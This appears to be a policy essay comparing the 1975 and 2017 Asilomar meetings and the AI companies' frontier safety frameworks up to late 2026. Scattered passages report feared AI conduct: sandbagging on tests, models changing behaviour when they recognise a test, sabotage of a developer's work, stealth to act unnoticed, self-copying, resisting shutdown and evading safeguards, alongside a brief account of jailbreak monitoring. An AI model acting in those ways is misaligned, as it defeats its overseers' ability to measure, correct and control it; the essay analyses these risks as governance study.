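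The panel came close to the narrowing that critics describe. Its members suggested reassuring the public about the fears that machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever more intelligent machines, and that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. They suggested turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges", such as privacy. But they set the larger fears aside because they thought them unlikely, which is a better reason than having no remedy. They also discussed legal liability, the targeting of weapons and malicious software that might study its victims, and they wanted more research on how to check what a complex system will do.

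Within about five years, many researchers had changed their minds. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, attributes this mainly to machines beginning to see and hear. He also explains that AI researchers could not easily copy the 1975 rules, under which containment did much to reduce the danger from recombinant DNA. They might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they could hardly restrict the underlying technology, because self-driving cars need it too. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI program to monitor them.

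In January 2015 Selman attended a conference in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the year before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies how to make very advanced AI safe, also sent people. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes how quickly the participants agreed that serious challenges lay ahead. FLI held its next AI conference at Asilomar.

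### Katja Grace's study of the precedent

Meanwhile, MIRI wanted to know whether the popular story of 1975 was true and what it meant for AI. For *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) drew on histories, published recollections and new interviews with Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church. She also asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, why preparing for AI risks might look unpromising. From that conversation she took six features to look for in 1975: a new kind of danger, little concern among leading scientists, a complicated prediction, a remedy with no other use, little feedback on whether the remedy was working, and action fifteen years or more in advance. If the biologists had succeeded under the same conditions, work on AI safety would look more promising.

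Grace found that the 1975 case shared several of these features. The danger was fairly new and hard to predict, people could not safely learn about it by trial and error, and most of the precautions were useful only if the danger was real. But many eminent biologists took the risk seriously, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk in 2015. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, and Baltimore told Grace that they had spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

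She then asked whether the rules would have worked if the organisms had been dangerous. Suppose that organisms escape λ times a month on average. The expected wait for the first escape is

T = 1/λ

months, so precautions that halve λ double the wait. In Grace's example there is about one escape a month. If the organism gives people a stomach ache, halving the escapes halves the harm. If it destroys civilisation, the same precautions buy about one extra month. Containment that usually works is therefore a good answer to most laboratory accidents but a poor one to a catastrophe that can happen only once, which is what many people at MIRI feared from AI.

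Grace treats the subjects that the organisers excluded mostly as background. She suggests that worries about two of them, weapons and human genetic engineering, may have helped to bring the conference about. The notes to her study contain better evidence for the critics. Berg, who ran the conference, said in his interview that the participants "felt they had no control over germ warfare" and that it seemed better to concentrate on the immediate issue, which is almost exactly what critics accuse them of. He was recalling events from forty years earlier, however, and Baltimore gave different reasons at the time. Grace also quotes Krimsky's account of the opening session, in which Baltimore warned that the values and politics surrounding genetic engineering would obscure the technical discussion.

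Grace lists the conference's narrow agenda among the factors that mattered. Berg and Baltimore credit that agenda for the conference's success. She mentions that Krimsky criticised it, but she does not decide who is right. She also found that the conference had plausibly averted regulation. MIRI's *New report* (2015) points out that whether this was good for society depends on whether such research is better left unregulated, a question she did not examine.

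She relies heavily on the organisers' memories. For example, she accepts their claim that companies followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, although the director of the NIH had told the Senate in the 1970s that he did not know what companies were doing. She is more sceptical about how scientists judge their own work. Berg, Watson and Singer had all noticed that people considered their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Even Pollack, whose telephone call started the affair, said he would probably have rationalised his worries away if they had affected his own research.

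### The 2017 meeting and its 90 per cent rule

FLI's conference, Beneficial AI 2017, opened at Asilomar on 5 January 2017, straight after a workshop where Grace spoke. Horvitz and Selman, who had led the 2009 panel, were on the organising committee. The sponsors included Tallinn, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists just over 150 attendees, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Economists and philosophers also came, as did the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigner from Human Rights Watch, and Eric Drexler, who had imagined the self-replicating assemblers of the nanotechnology debate.

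Two of the five half-day sessions were about human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The other three covered the economy, law and ethics, and a mixture of subjects. Scott Alexander, who attended, joked in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex, that respectable topics like unemployment gave researchers an excuse to come and hear about superintelligence. If he was right, the organisers had reversed the approach of 1975, when Berg and his colleagues won scientists' agreement partly by excluding speculative subjects.

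Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had begun by collecting published views on how to manage AI and condensing them into a list of principles. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups discussed it, added some principles and wrote competing versions of others. The staff then surveyed everyone on every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants, according to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

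A rule like this removes whatever people disagree about, whether or not they know how to control it. If everyone answered the survey, 16 objectors could block a principle. By contrast, the organisers of the 2025 biotechnology meeting at Asilomar published anything that 10 per cent endorsed. The principles that survive are likely to be vague, and Alexander called most of them "generic platitudes". Supporters did not necessarily agree about priorities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list although he thought one principle, which warned against assuming any upper limit on future AI, distracted people from job losses and terrorism. FLI's account does not list the proposals that failed, so it is hard to know what the rule kept out.

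### What the 23 principles cover

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three headings: research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Sorting the principles by subject shows their range better, though a few would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Principles | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct and purpose of research | 5 | Beneficial aims, money for studying AI's effects, contact with policymakers, cooperation, no cutting corners on safety |
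| Safety and human control | 4 | Verifiable safety, goals that match human values, human choice over what to delegate, strict control of self-improving systems |
| Explanation and responsibility | 3 | Ways to find out why a system did harm, explanations of AI's part in court decisions, moral responsibility for designers |
| Rights and dignity | 3 | Respect for dignity, freedom and cultural diversity, control over personal data |
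| Who benefits | 3 | Wide sharing of benefits and prosperity, superintelligence only for the good of all humanity |
| Power and weapons | 2 | Respect for civic processes, no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| Planning for very advanced AI | 3 | No assumed ceiling on capabilities, planning for profound change, precautions in proportion to risk |

The 23 principles of 2017 covered a wide range of topics, and most dealt with problems that experts could not control. This counts strongly against the usual criticism that experts reduce a technology's problems to those they can fix. Only four of the principles are mainly about keeping systems safe and under control. Nobody in 2017 knew how to share the wealth from AI fairly, guarantee that a highly autonomous machine's goals matched human values, or prevent an arms race, yet the principles address all three. The biologists of 1975 had ruled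 weapons out of discussion, but the AI researchers included a principle on them.

The principles still don't mention discrimination or environmental harm, although biased algorithms came up at the meeting. They also leave out the option of not building advanced AI at all. The preamble predicts "amazing opportunities" from AI's continued development, and the principle on superintelligence only sets conditions for building it. The organisers of the 1975 and 2010 meetings had also left out the option of rejecting a technology altogether.

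### The comparison with biotechnology

In *Getting democracy wrong* (*Journal of Digital Social Research*, 2024), Blue and Hogan place the AI principles in a line of Asilomar-style governance that runs from recombinant DNA through geoengineering and gene editing. They argue that FLI used the process to promote longtermism, a movement that gives great moral weight to people in the distant future, and that the process left the public out and strengthened industry's control over the rules.

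Blue and Hogan recognise that the AI meeting differed in substance from the 1975 one, where the biologists kept to the risks they knew best. In Blue and Hogan's view, FLI emphasised unknown future dangers and played down harms that researchers had already documented, such as surveillance, racism and poor working conditions. Their criticism here is that the experts chose the wrong problem, which fits the AI case better than the complaint that experts see only what they can fix.

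Blue and Hogan's evidence is uneven. They report more than 1,000 participants, roughly six times as many as Conn names. They say Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, was conspicuously absent, but she is on Conn's list. So is Kate Crawford, who spoke on the AI and law panel and whose book they cite on AI's environmental damage. They also say much of the conference was about ways to circumvent regulation, but no session in the programme had that subject, and one of the legal speakers, Matt Scherer, talked about protecting the public from AI's risks.

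They are right, however, that the public was left out. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes the institute's conferences as "invite-only", and people who weren't invited could not shape the draft. Alexander wrote that most participants were American or European and had few contacts among Chinese or Russian AI researchers. Blue and Hogan also name Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble as absent, and none of them is on Conn's list. All three study how automated systems discriminate, the subject missing from the principles. The participants were therefore a narrow group, though broader than in 1975, when nearly everyone was a scientist.

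The charge about industry is harder to judge. Companies were well represented, and Blue and Hogan notice that the privacy principle covers the data people generate but not the data others collect about them. That gap suits technology firms. But the principles gave companies no new powers, and a firm that followed those on race avoidance and shared prosperity would lose money.

### The 2023 pause letter

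In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter quotes the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and says this was not happening. The pause was meant to give laboratories and outside experts time to agree on safety rules. This call for a pause came after the AI principles were written, whereas the biologists had paused before writing theirs.

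Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days. Blue and Hogan report that the four objected that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the software can do and shift responsibility away from the companies that build and sell it. They wanted laws requiring those companies to disclose how their systems work.

The two sides framed the problem differently, and each side's remedy did little for the other's concern. A pause in training would have left every existing system running, including any that discriminated, and a disclosure law would not have stopped anyone from training a more dangerous model.

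The two sides also weighed the stakes differently. Under one of the Asilomar principles, precautions should match a risk's "expected impact", which brings back the formula R = P × C that Brian Wynne criticised in the 1980s. The ethicist Patrick Lin, who signed the principles, said in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that this kind of calculation might fail for catastrophes. His example was a 0.000001 per cent chance of a disaster that affects everyone. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, that comes to 80 expected deaths. If one also counts a hundred trillion people who might otherwise live in the future, the expected loss rises to a million lives, which outweighs many present harms.

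Blue and Hogan object to longtermism largely because it counts those future people. But supporters of a pause did not have to count them. A 1 per cent chance of disaster means 80 million expected deaths among people already alive. For these supporters, the argument was about how likely the disaster was and how soon it might come.

Critics said the letter distracted people from present harms, but Blue and Hogan do not measure whether it did. The letter also included questions about propaganda and lost jobs. That October, FLI and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for three American policies to address both current harms and future threats.

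### Principles without enforcement

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) calls the principles "aspirational goals". More than 5,700 people have signed them, including MIRI's staff, according to its *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Signing does not commit anyone to a particular action. Under one principle, for example, AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", but nobody is responsible for deciding when that is. Biologists who ignored the rules that followed the 1975 conference could lose their NIH grants. By 2017 companies were paying for much of the most advanced AI research, so no public funder had that kind of power over them.

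Lin told Gizmodo that another obstacle was that the participants were setting standards for "a field that has no cohesive identity". Doctors and lawyers need training and a licence, so their professions can enforce a code of ethics, but anyone who can write code can call themselves a programmer. He thought principles were much better than nothing but would make a poor main line of defence.

Some politicians liked the principles. A resolution introduced in California's legislature in the 2023–2024 session recites them (LegiScan, *CA ACR96*), though a resolution of this type expresses an opinion and does not create law. Experts have also kept using the format. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published a new set, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, after more than 100 people met at Asilomar that April. The meeting's secretariat adopted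 these principles itself.

The pause letter was the clearest test of whether the 2017 principles could restrain anyone. The biologists of 1974 had offered to stop their own experiments, but most of the letter's signatories were not training large models, and no leading laboratory agreed to pause.

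## 2023 to 2026: how AI companies' safety frameworks define risk

In September 2023, six months after the pause letter, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised to stop training in certain circumstances, and it would decide for itself whether those circumstances had arisen. OpenAI published a framework in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

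That same month, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments at a government summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, naming the severe risks it assessed and the point at which each risk became intolerable. "In the extreme", a company that could not keep a risk below that point would not develop or deploy the model. The companies agreed to take advice on these limits, including from governments, but each company set its own.

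The frameworks share a procedure. A company first names a severe harm, such as a deliberately started epidemic. It then sets a capability threshold, the ability a model would need to make that harm much more likely. Staff test each new model for that ability and add safeguards if they find it or can't rule it out. Finally, executives decide whether to release the model. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model called Astra. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

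If a company doesn't name a harm at the first step, its framework requires no test or safeguard for that harm, and executives don't have to consider it before release.

### Which risks get on the list

The ninth version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach when publishing a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

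| Company and version | Risks covered | Rule for adding a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds), sabotage by AI systems, automated research | No fixed test, but the harm must be catastrophic and the board must approve changes to the policy |
| OpenAI, 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible |
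| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Trace how a model could cause severe harm, then find the least ability it would need (the company's approach since 2024) |

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

OpenAI has come closest to turning this narrowing into a written rule. Its main list includes a capability only if it meets all five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, so a danger that nobody can measure does not qualify, however severe it might be. OpenAI softens this with a second list of "research categories" for dangers that may be severe but do not yet meet the criteria. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately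 does badly on a test. OpenAI is trying to develop tests for these dangers but has set no thresholds for them so far.

Anthropic made a similar choice within one of its categories. Its threshold for automated research covers any field in which very fast progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now the company tests only for AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". Its better reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner, but this is still an example of experts starting with the part of a problem they can measure.

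The critics' other charge, that experts list only what they can control, fits these frameworks badly, because the companies' lists have been limited more by what they can measure than by what they can control. Anthropic lists the danger that a very capable model could sabotage the work of the company that built it, though nobody has a dependable way to prevent this. For its most advanced threshold, Anthropic admits that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

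### The borrowing from biosafety levels

Anthropic's first policy defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which the company said it had modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Those run from BSL-1, for microbes that don't usually make healthy adults ill, to BSL-4, for viruses like Ebola, and are related to the P1 to P4 laboratories of the 1976 NIH guidelines. Anthropic put a chess program at ASL-1 and its own 2023 models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act on its own. The company put off defining ASL-4.

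The comparison holds for the basic idea of matching precautions to the hazard. In 1975 it let biologists who disagreed about the danger vote for the same rules, and it can let AI researchers agree on rules even if they disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. Both schemes also provided for holding off when precautions fell short. The biologists deferred experiments that no laboratory could make safe, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

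AI developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, whereas a microbiologist working with Ebola already knows what is in the tube. Their situation is closer to the shotgun experiment of 1975, in which a biologist had to assume the worst about random pieces of DNA. AI companies do something similar when they add safeguards because they can't rule out an ability. But their tests can miss abilities that a model has. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try a question several times and counting the best answer. Unlike bacteria, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

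The analogy with containment is weakest once a company releases a model, because the company wants the public to use it, whereas biologists contain an organism to keep it away from the public. Most of the safeguards are therefore filters on a product already in use, and release resembles the field tests of ice-minus bacteria more than work in a sealed laboratory. Containment applies more literally to the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.

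Anthropic has given up much of the analogy. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below, explaining that capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. A model may be excellent at programming and poor at virology, so a single level describes it badly. By 2026 Anthropic had decided that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. It now uses ASLs only to describe protections already in place, and wants developers of future models to argue that their safeguards are good enough. This is more flexible, but developers can no longer look up which protections a future model needs, the way biologists could for their experiments in 1975.

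### Help with a biological weapon

Anthropic's list of harms covers, for example, a biology graduate using Claude, the company's family of models, to make a dangerous virus. A model crosses the first threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, had this ability, so it released the model with its ASL-3 protections.

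The graduate's request would then meet several barriers. Anthropic (2026) describes four layers, which it first set out as plans in 2024:

- checks on who gets which kind of access
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and can block them
- slower monitoring, in which a simple model can pass suspicious conversations to a more advanced one
- a search for new "jailbreaks", or ways round the safeguards, so that staff can fix them quickly

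A vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask the same questions can get an exemption from the classifiers. Like the containment rules of 1975, the classifiers are mostly based on the material, not the reason for wanting it, but the exemptions take that reason into account.

A second threshold concerns teams with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. It applies when a model can do the work of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could help such a team develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a well-funded team is unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or steal it. This would probably require security at roughly "SL4", a level defined by the RAND research institute and meant to withstand most routine operations by leading state hackers. For itself, Anthropic promises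 protections at least as strong as those for the first threshold, applied to more kinds of request. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them.

In the last step, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They may go ahead without meeting the industry-wide recommendation, but they must explain in a published Risk Report why they think the benefits justify the risks. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must also approve the report.

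### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

Suppose a man talks to Claude every evening, gradually stops seeing his friends and can't cope when the service is down. Anthropic's policy excludes his case at the first step, since it covers only "the most severe potential harms", such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A million similar cases might not qualify either, because the policy contains no method for adding up smaller harms to many people. Anthropic therefore has no threshold for how dependent its users may become, and the policy does not require staff to test for dependence or executives to consider it before release.

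Anthropic refers concerns outside the policy, including such harms, to its research on AI's effects on society and to its Usage Policy, the rules its customers must follow. But those rules are of little help here, since the man has not misused anything.

The other two frameworks would probably leave him out as well. Google DeepMind's closest category, harmful manipulation, covers someone misusing a model to change other people's beliefs or behaviour. OpenAI requires severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and dependence usually builds up slowly. OpenAI can test for dependence, though. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, outside the Preparedness Framework. So a company can deal with a harm that its framework omits, but it has not said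 in advance how much of that harm would stop a release.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first framework included persuasion as one of its four risk categories. In August 2024, the company rated its GPT-4o model a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk for the other three. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk (Fortune, 2025), so a more persuasive model could have failed the company's own test for release.

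In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may work, but none sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must withhold a model. The five criteria suggest that OpenAI removed the category because propaganda rarely does immediate or irreversible harm. Fortune found experts divided over the new version as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories and its greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

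Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and introduced a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. The company said its revisions drew on work with outside experts and on experience with earlier versions. When a reporter asked what it was doing to limit the danger, a representative said the company was tracking the ability and had developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The reply was about measurement and gave little idea of what would happen if a model did badly.

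In the tests, researchers first record what each participant thinks about a subject. As in a clinical trial, they then assign participants at random to one of three groups. One group uses an AI model explicitly instructed to steer them, another uses a model without explicit instructions to do so, and the third uses no AI. Afterwards, the researchers measure whether participants' attitudes and behaviour have changed. Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes efficacy, which is how well a model manipulates people, from propensity, which is how readily it tries. It still calls the threshold "exploratory".

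Two companies with similar technology thus made opposite choices within a year about what to include, which would be very unlikely if the science settled what belongs in a framework. Google DeepMind also listed the danger while still working out how to measure it and before having an established remedy. OpenAI's criteria would have kept such a danger off its main list until somebody had a good test for it.

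Google DeepMind's latest revision changed less. It merged misalignment with automated AI research and added lower "tracked" levels, including one for stealth and situational awareness, abilities that would help a model act without its developers noticing. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new levels but says the governance section is thin and the company still relies mainly on its own judgement.

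### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic has changed its list of risks less than its promises about them. In October 2024 it shifted the list's priorities more than it narrowed the list. The company downgraded one threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, to a "checkpoint" that leads only to more tests and faster preparation. It explained that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protections. It also added a threshold for automated AI research, because rapid advances might outpace its ability to assess new dangers.

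The timing of the 14 May 2025 revision is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal the model. The standard had previously excluded only insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections for the first time. The stated reason for the change makes sense, though. The main fear at that level was that large numbers of people would get unfiltered help with weapons, and Anthropic thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees.

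The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The new version replaced that commitment with plans for the company and recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It granted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

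Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in only two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
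- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The situation that seems most likely falls in between, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both positions are weaker than the Seoul commitment, in which companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within their limits, with no exception for competition.

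Whether Anthropic's argument is right depends on how rivals respond to restraint. If they take the lead, a pause by one company achieves little. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that rivals often copy good behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes telling new recruits to explain to the companies they had turned down which safety practice had attracted them. He says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that the effect is strongest when the company setting the example is in the lead. If he is right, an unconditional promise to pause might also have influenced competitors.

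The 2026 policy is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, disclose when it has redacted anything, and share the complete report with at least 200 employees. It has also promised to commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures.

### Scores for twelve companies

A comparison of twelve companies' frameworks found that most of them promise little. The researchers scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and the Canadian company Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The scoring predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

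The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and the exact percentages depend on the weights they chose. Their most useful figure is therefore 54 per cent, the score a company would get by adopting the best practices already in use among the twelve. That is three times the median. The researchers' main complaint is that the frameworks are vague, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. Only one of the four headings concerns which risks a framework covers, so a company could improve its score considerably and still leave out emotional dependence.

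### Crossing a threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was the first of its most demanding thresholds to become relevant. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress is at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because AI is now doing the work.

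"Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective computing power by *g*, a year at double speed multiplies it by

g × g = g²

In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, so *g* is 9. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. Doubling every researcher's output might not double the speed of progress, since research also needs computing power and time for experiments.

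Anthropic revised the definition in July 2026. Under the revision, AI tools that double the rate of progress do not meet the threshold if they only offset a slowdown, such as a chip shortage that would otherwise have halved the rate. The company reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, and that a steady trend gives less reason to expect this. It admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". Four months later it concluded that it had met the threshold, which weakens any suspicion that it had moved the threshold out of reach.

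Outsiders had already been questioning its judgement by then. In February Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of this threshold, but conceded that such decisions were becoming more subjective than it would like. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's Risk Report from that month and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey about the model's use that had too few respondents and badly framed questions (METR, 2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

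METR also did its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result. Capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and reports Anthropic's reason, which was that the evidence could help other developers to speed up. That concern is reasonable, but it means a company is withholding most of the strongest evidence about a danger to the public.

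In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Some of her colleagues at METR worked on the study, but she did not. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published an assessment in which it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the research.

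Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. The policy lists what the company plans to do in that case, including ambitious security research, keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of trouble, and testing more systematically how its models behave. An outside expert must also review any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model over the threshold. Reviewers may publish their criticisms but can't veto a decision. Read literally, the policy may not have required even this review as of 10 November, because Anthropic had not found that any existing model was over the threshold.

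Twenty days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the models to safety projects. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco,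 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Neither of the two situations in which Anthropic had promised to delay seems to have applied. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is hardly a clear lead, and he did not claim that every rival had strong protections. The voluntary delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back when its framework doesn't require it to, but it is a smaller step than the field-wide moratorium of 1974.

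Amodei does not want to leave such choices to companies. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, in the same essay, he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Until February, Anthropic had promised to apply much the same rule to itself.

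## What the AI frameworks leave out, and who decides

AI companies had named several of the missing concerns before they wrote their safety frameworks. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Two months later, Google promised in its AI Principles to avoid unfair bias. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that AI would affect jobs.

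Other people had already raised the problems that the AI frameworks leave out. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA at MIT, warned in 1976 that even brief contact with a simple program could produce delusions in ordinary people. In a 2021 paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned that large language models used a great deal of energy and repeated the prejudices in their training data. Gebru had already left Google in a dispute over a draft of the paper. The pause letter of March 2023 asked whether anyone should build machines that might outsmart people.

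The public was uneasy too. In a Pew Research Center survey published three weeks before Anthropic's first policy, 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI. A Pew comparison from April 2025 found that 56 per cent of the public but only 25 per cent of AI experts were highly concerned about job losses, while 55 per cent of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Experts may worry less about jobs because they understand the technology better, or because their own jobs look safe. Either way, a list of dangers that experts draw up alone will probably give jobs less weight than the public would. The critics therefore have a strong case on the check for prior concerns.

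### METR, the companies and their advisers

The format of the frameworks came from outside the companies. METR, a non-profit that has reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced the idea in 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR sells no AI models, so its role is evidence against explaining the frameworks only as industry protecting itself.

The companies still chose which dangers to include, and they borrowed from one another. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's framework, and Google DeepMind cites documents from Anthropic and OpenAI as background.

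Their outside advisers are mostly technical. OpenAI takes feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent experts, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government and its partners. In December 2025 it announced a Frontier Risk Council, which would bring in experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). These people are well suited to advise on hacking. But OpenAI's list does not include the people who use its products or trade unions, which had seats on the British genetic engineering group in the 1970s.

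### Reasons for leaving subjects out

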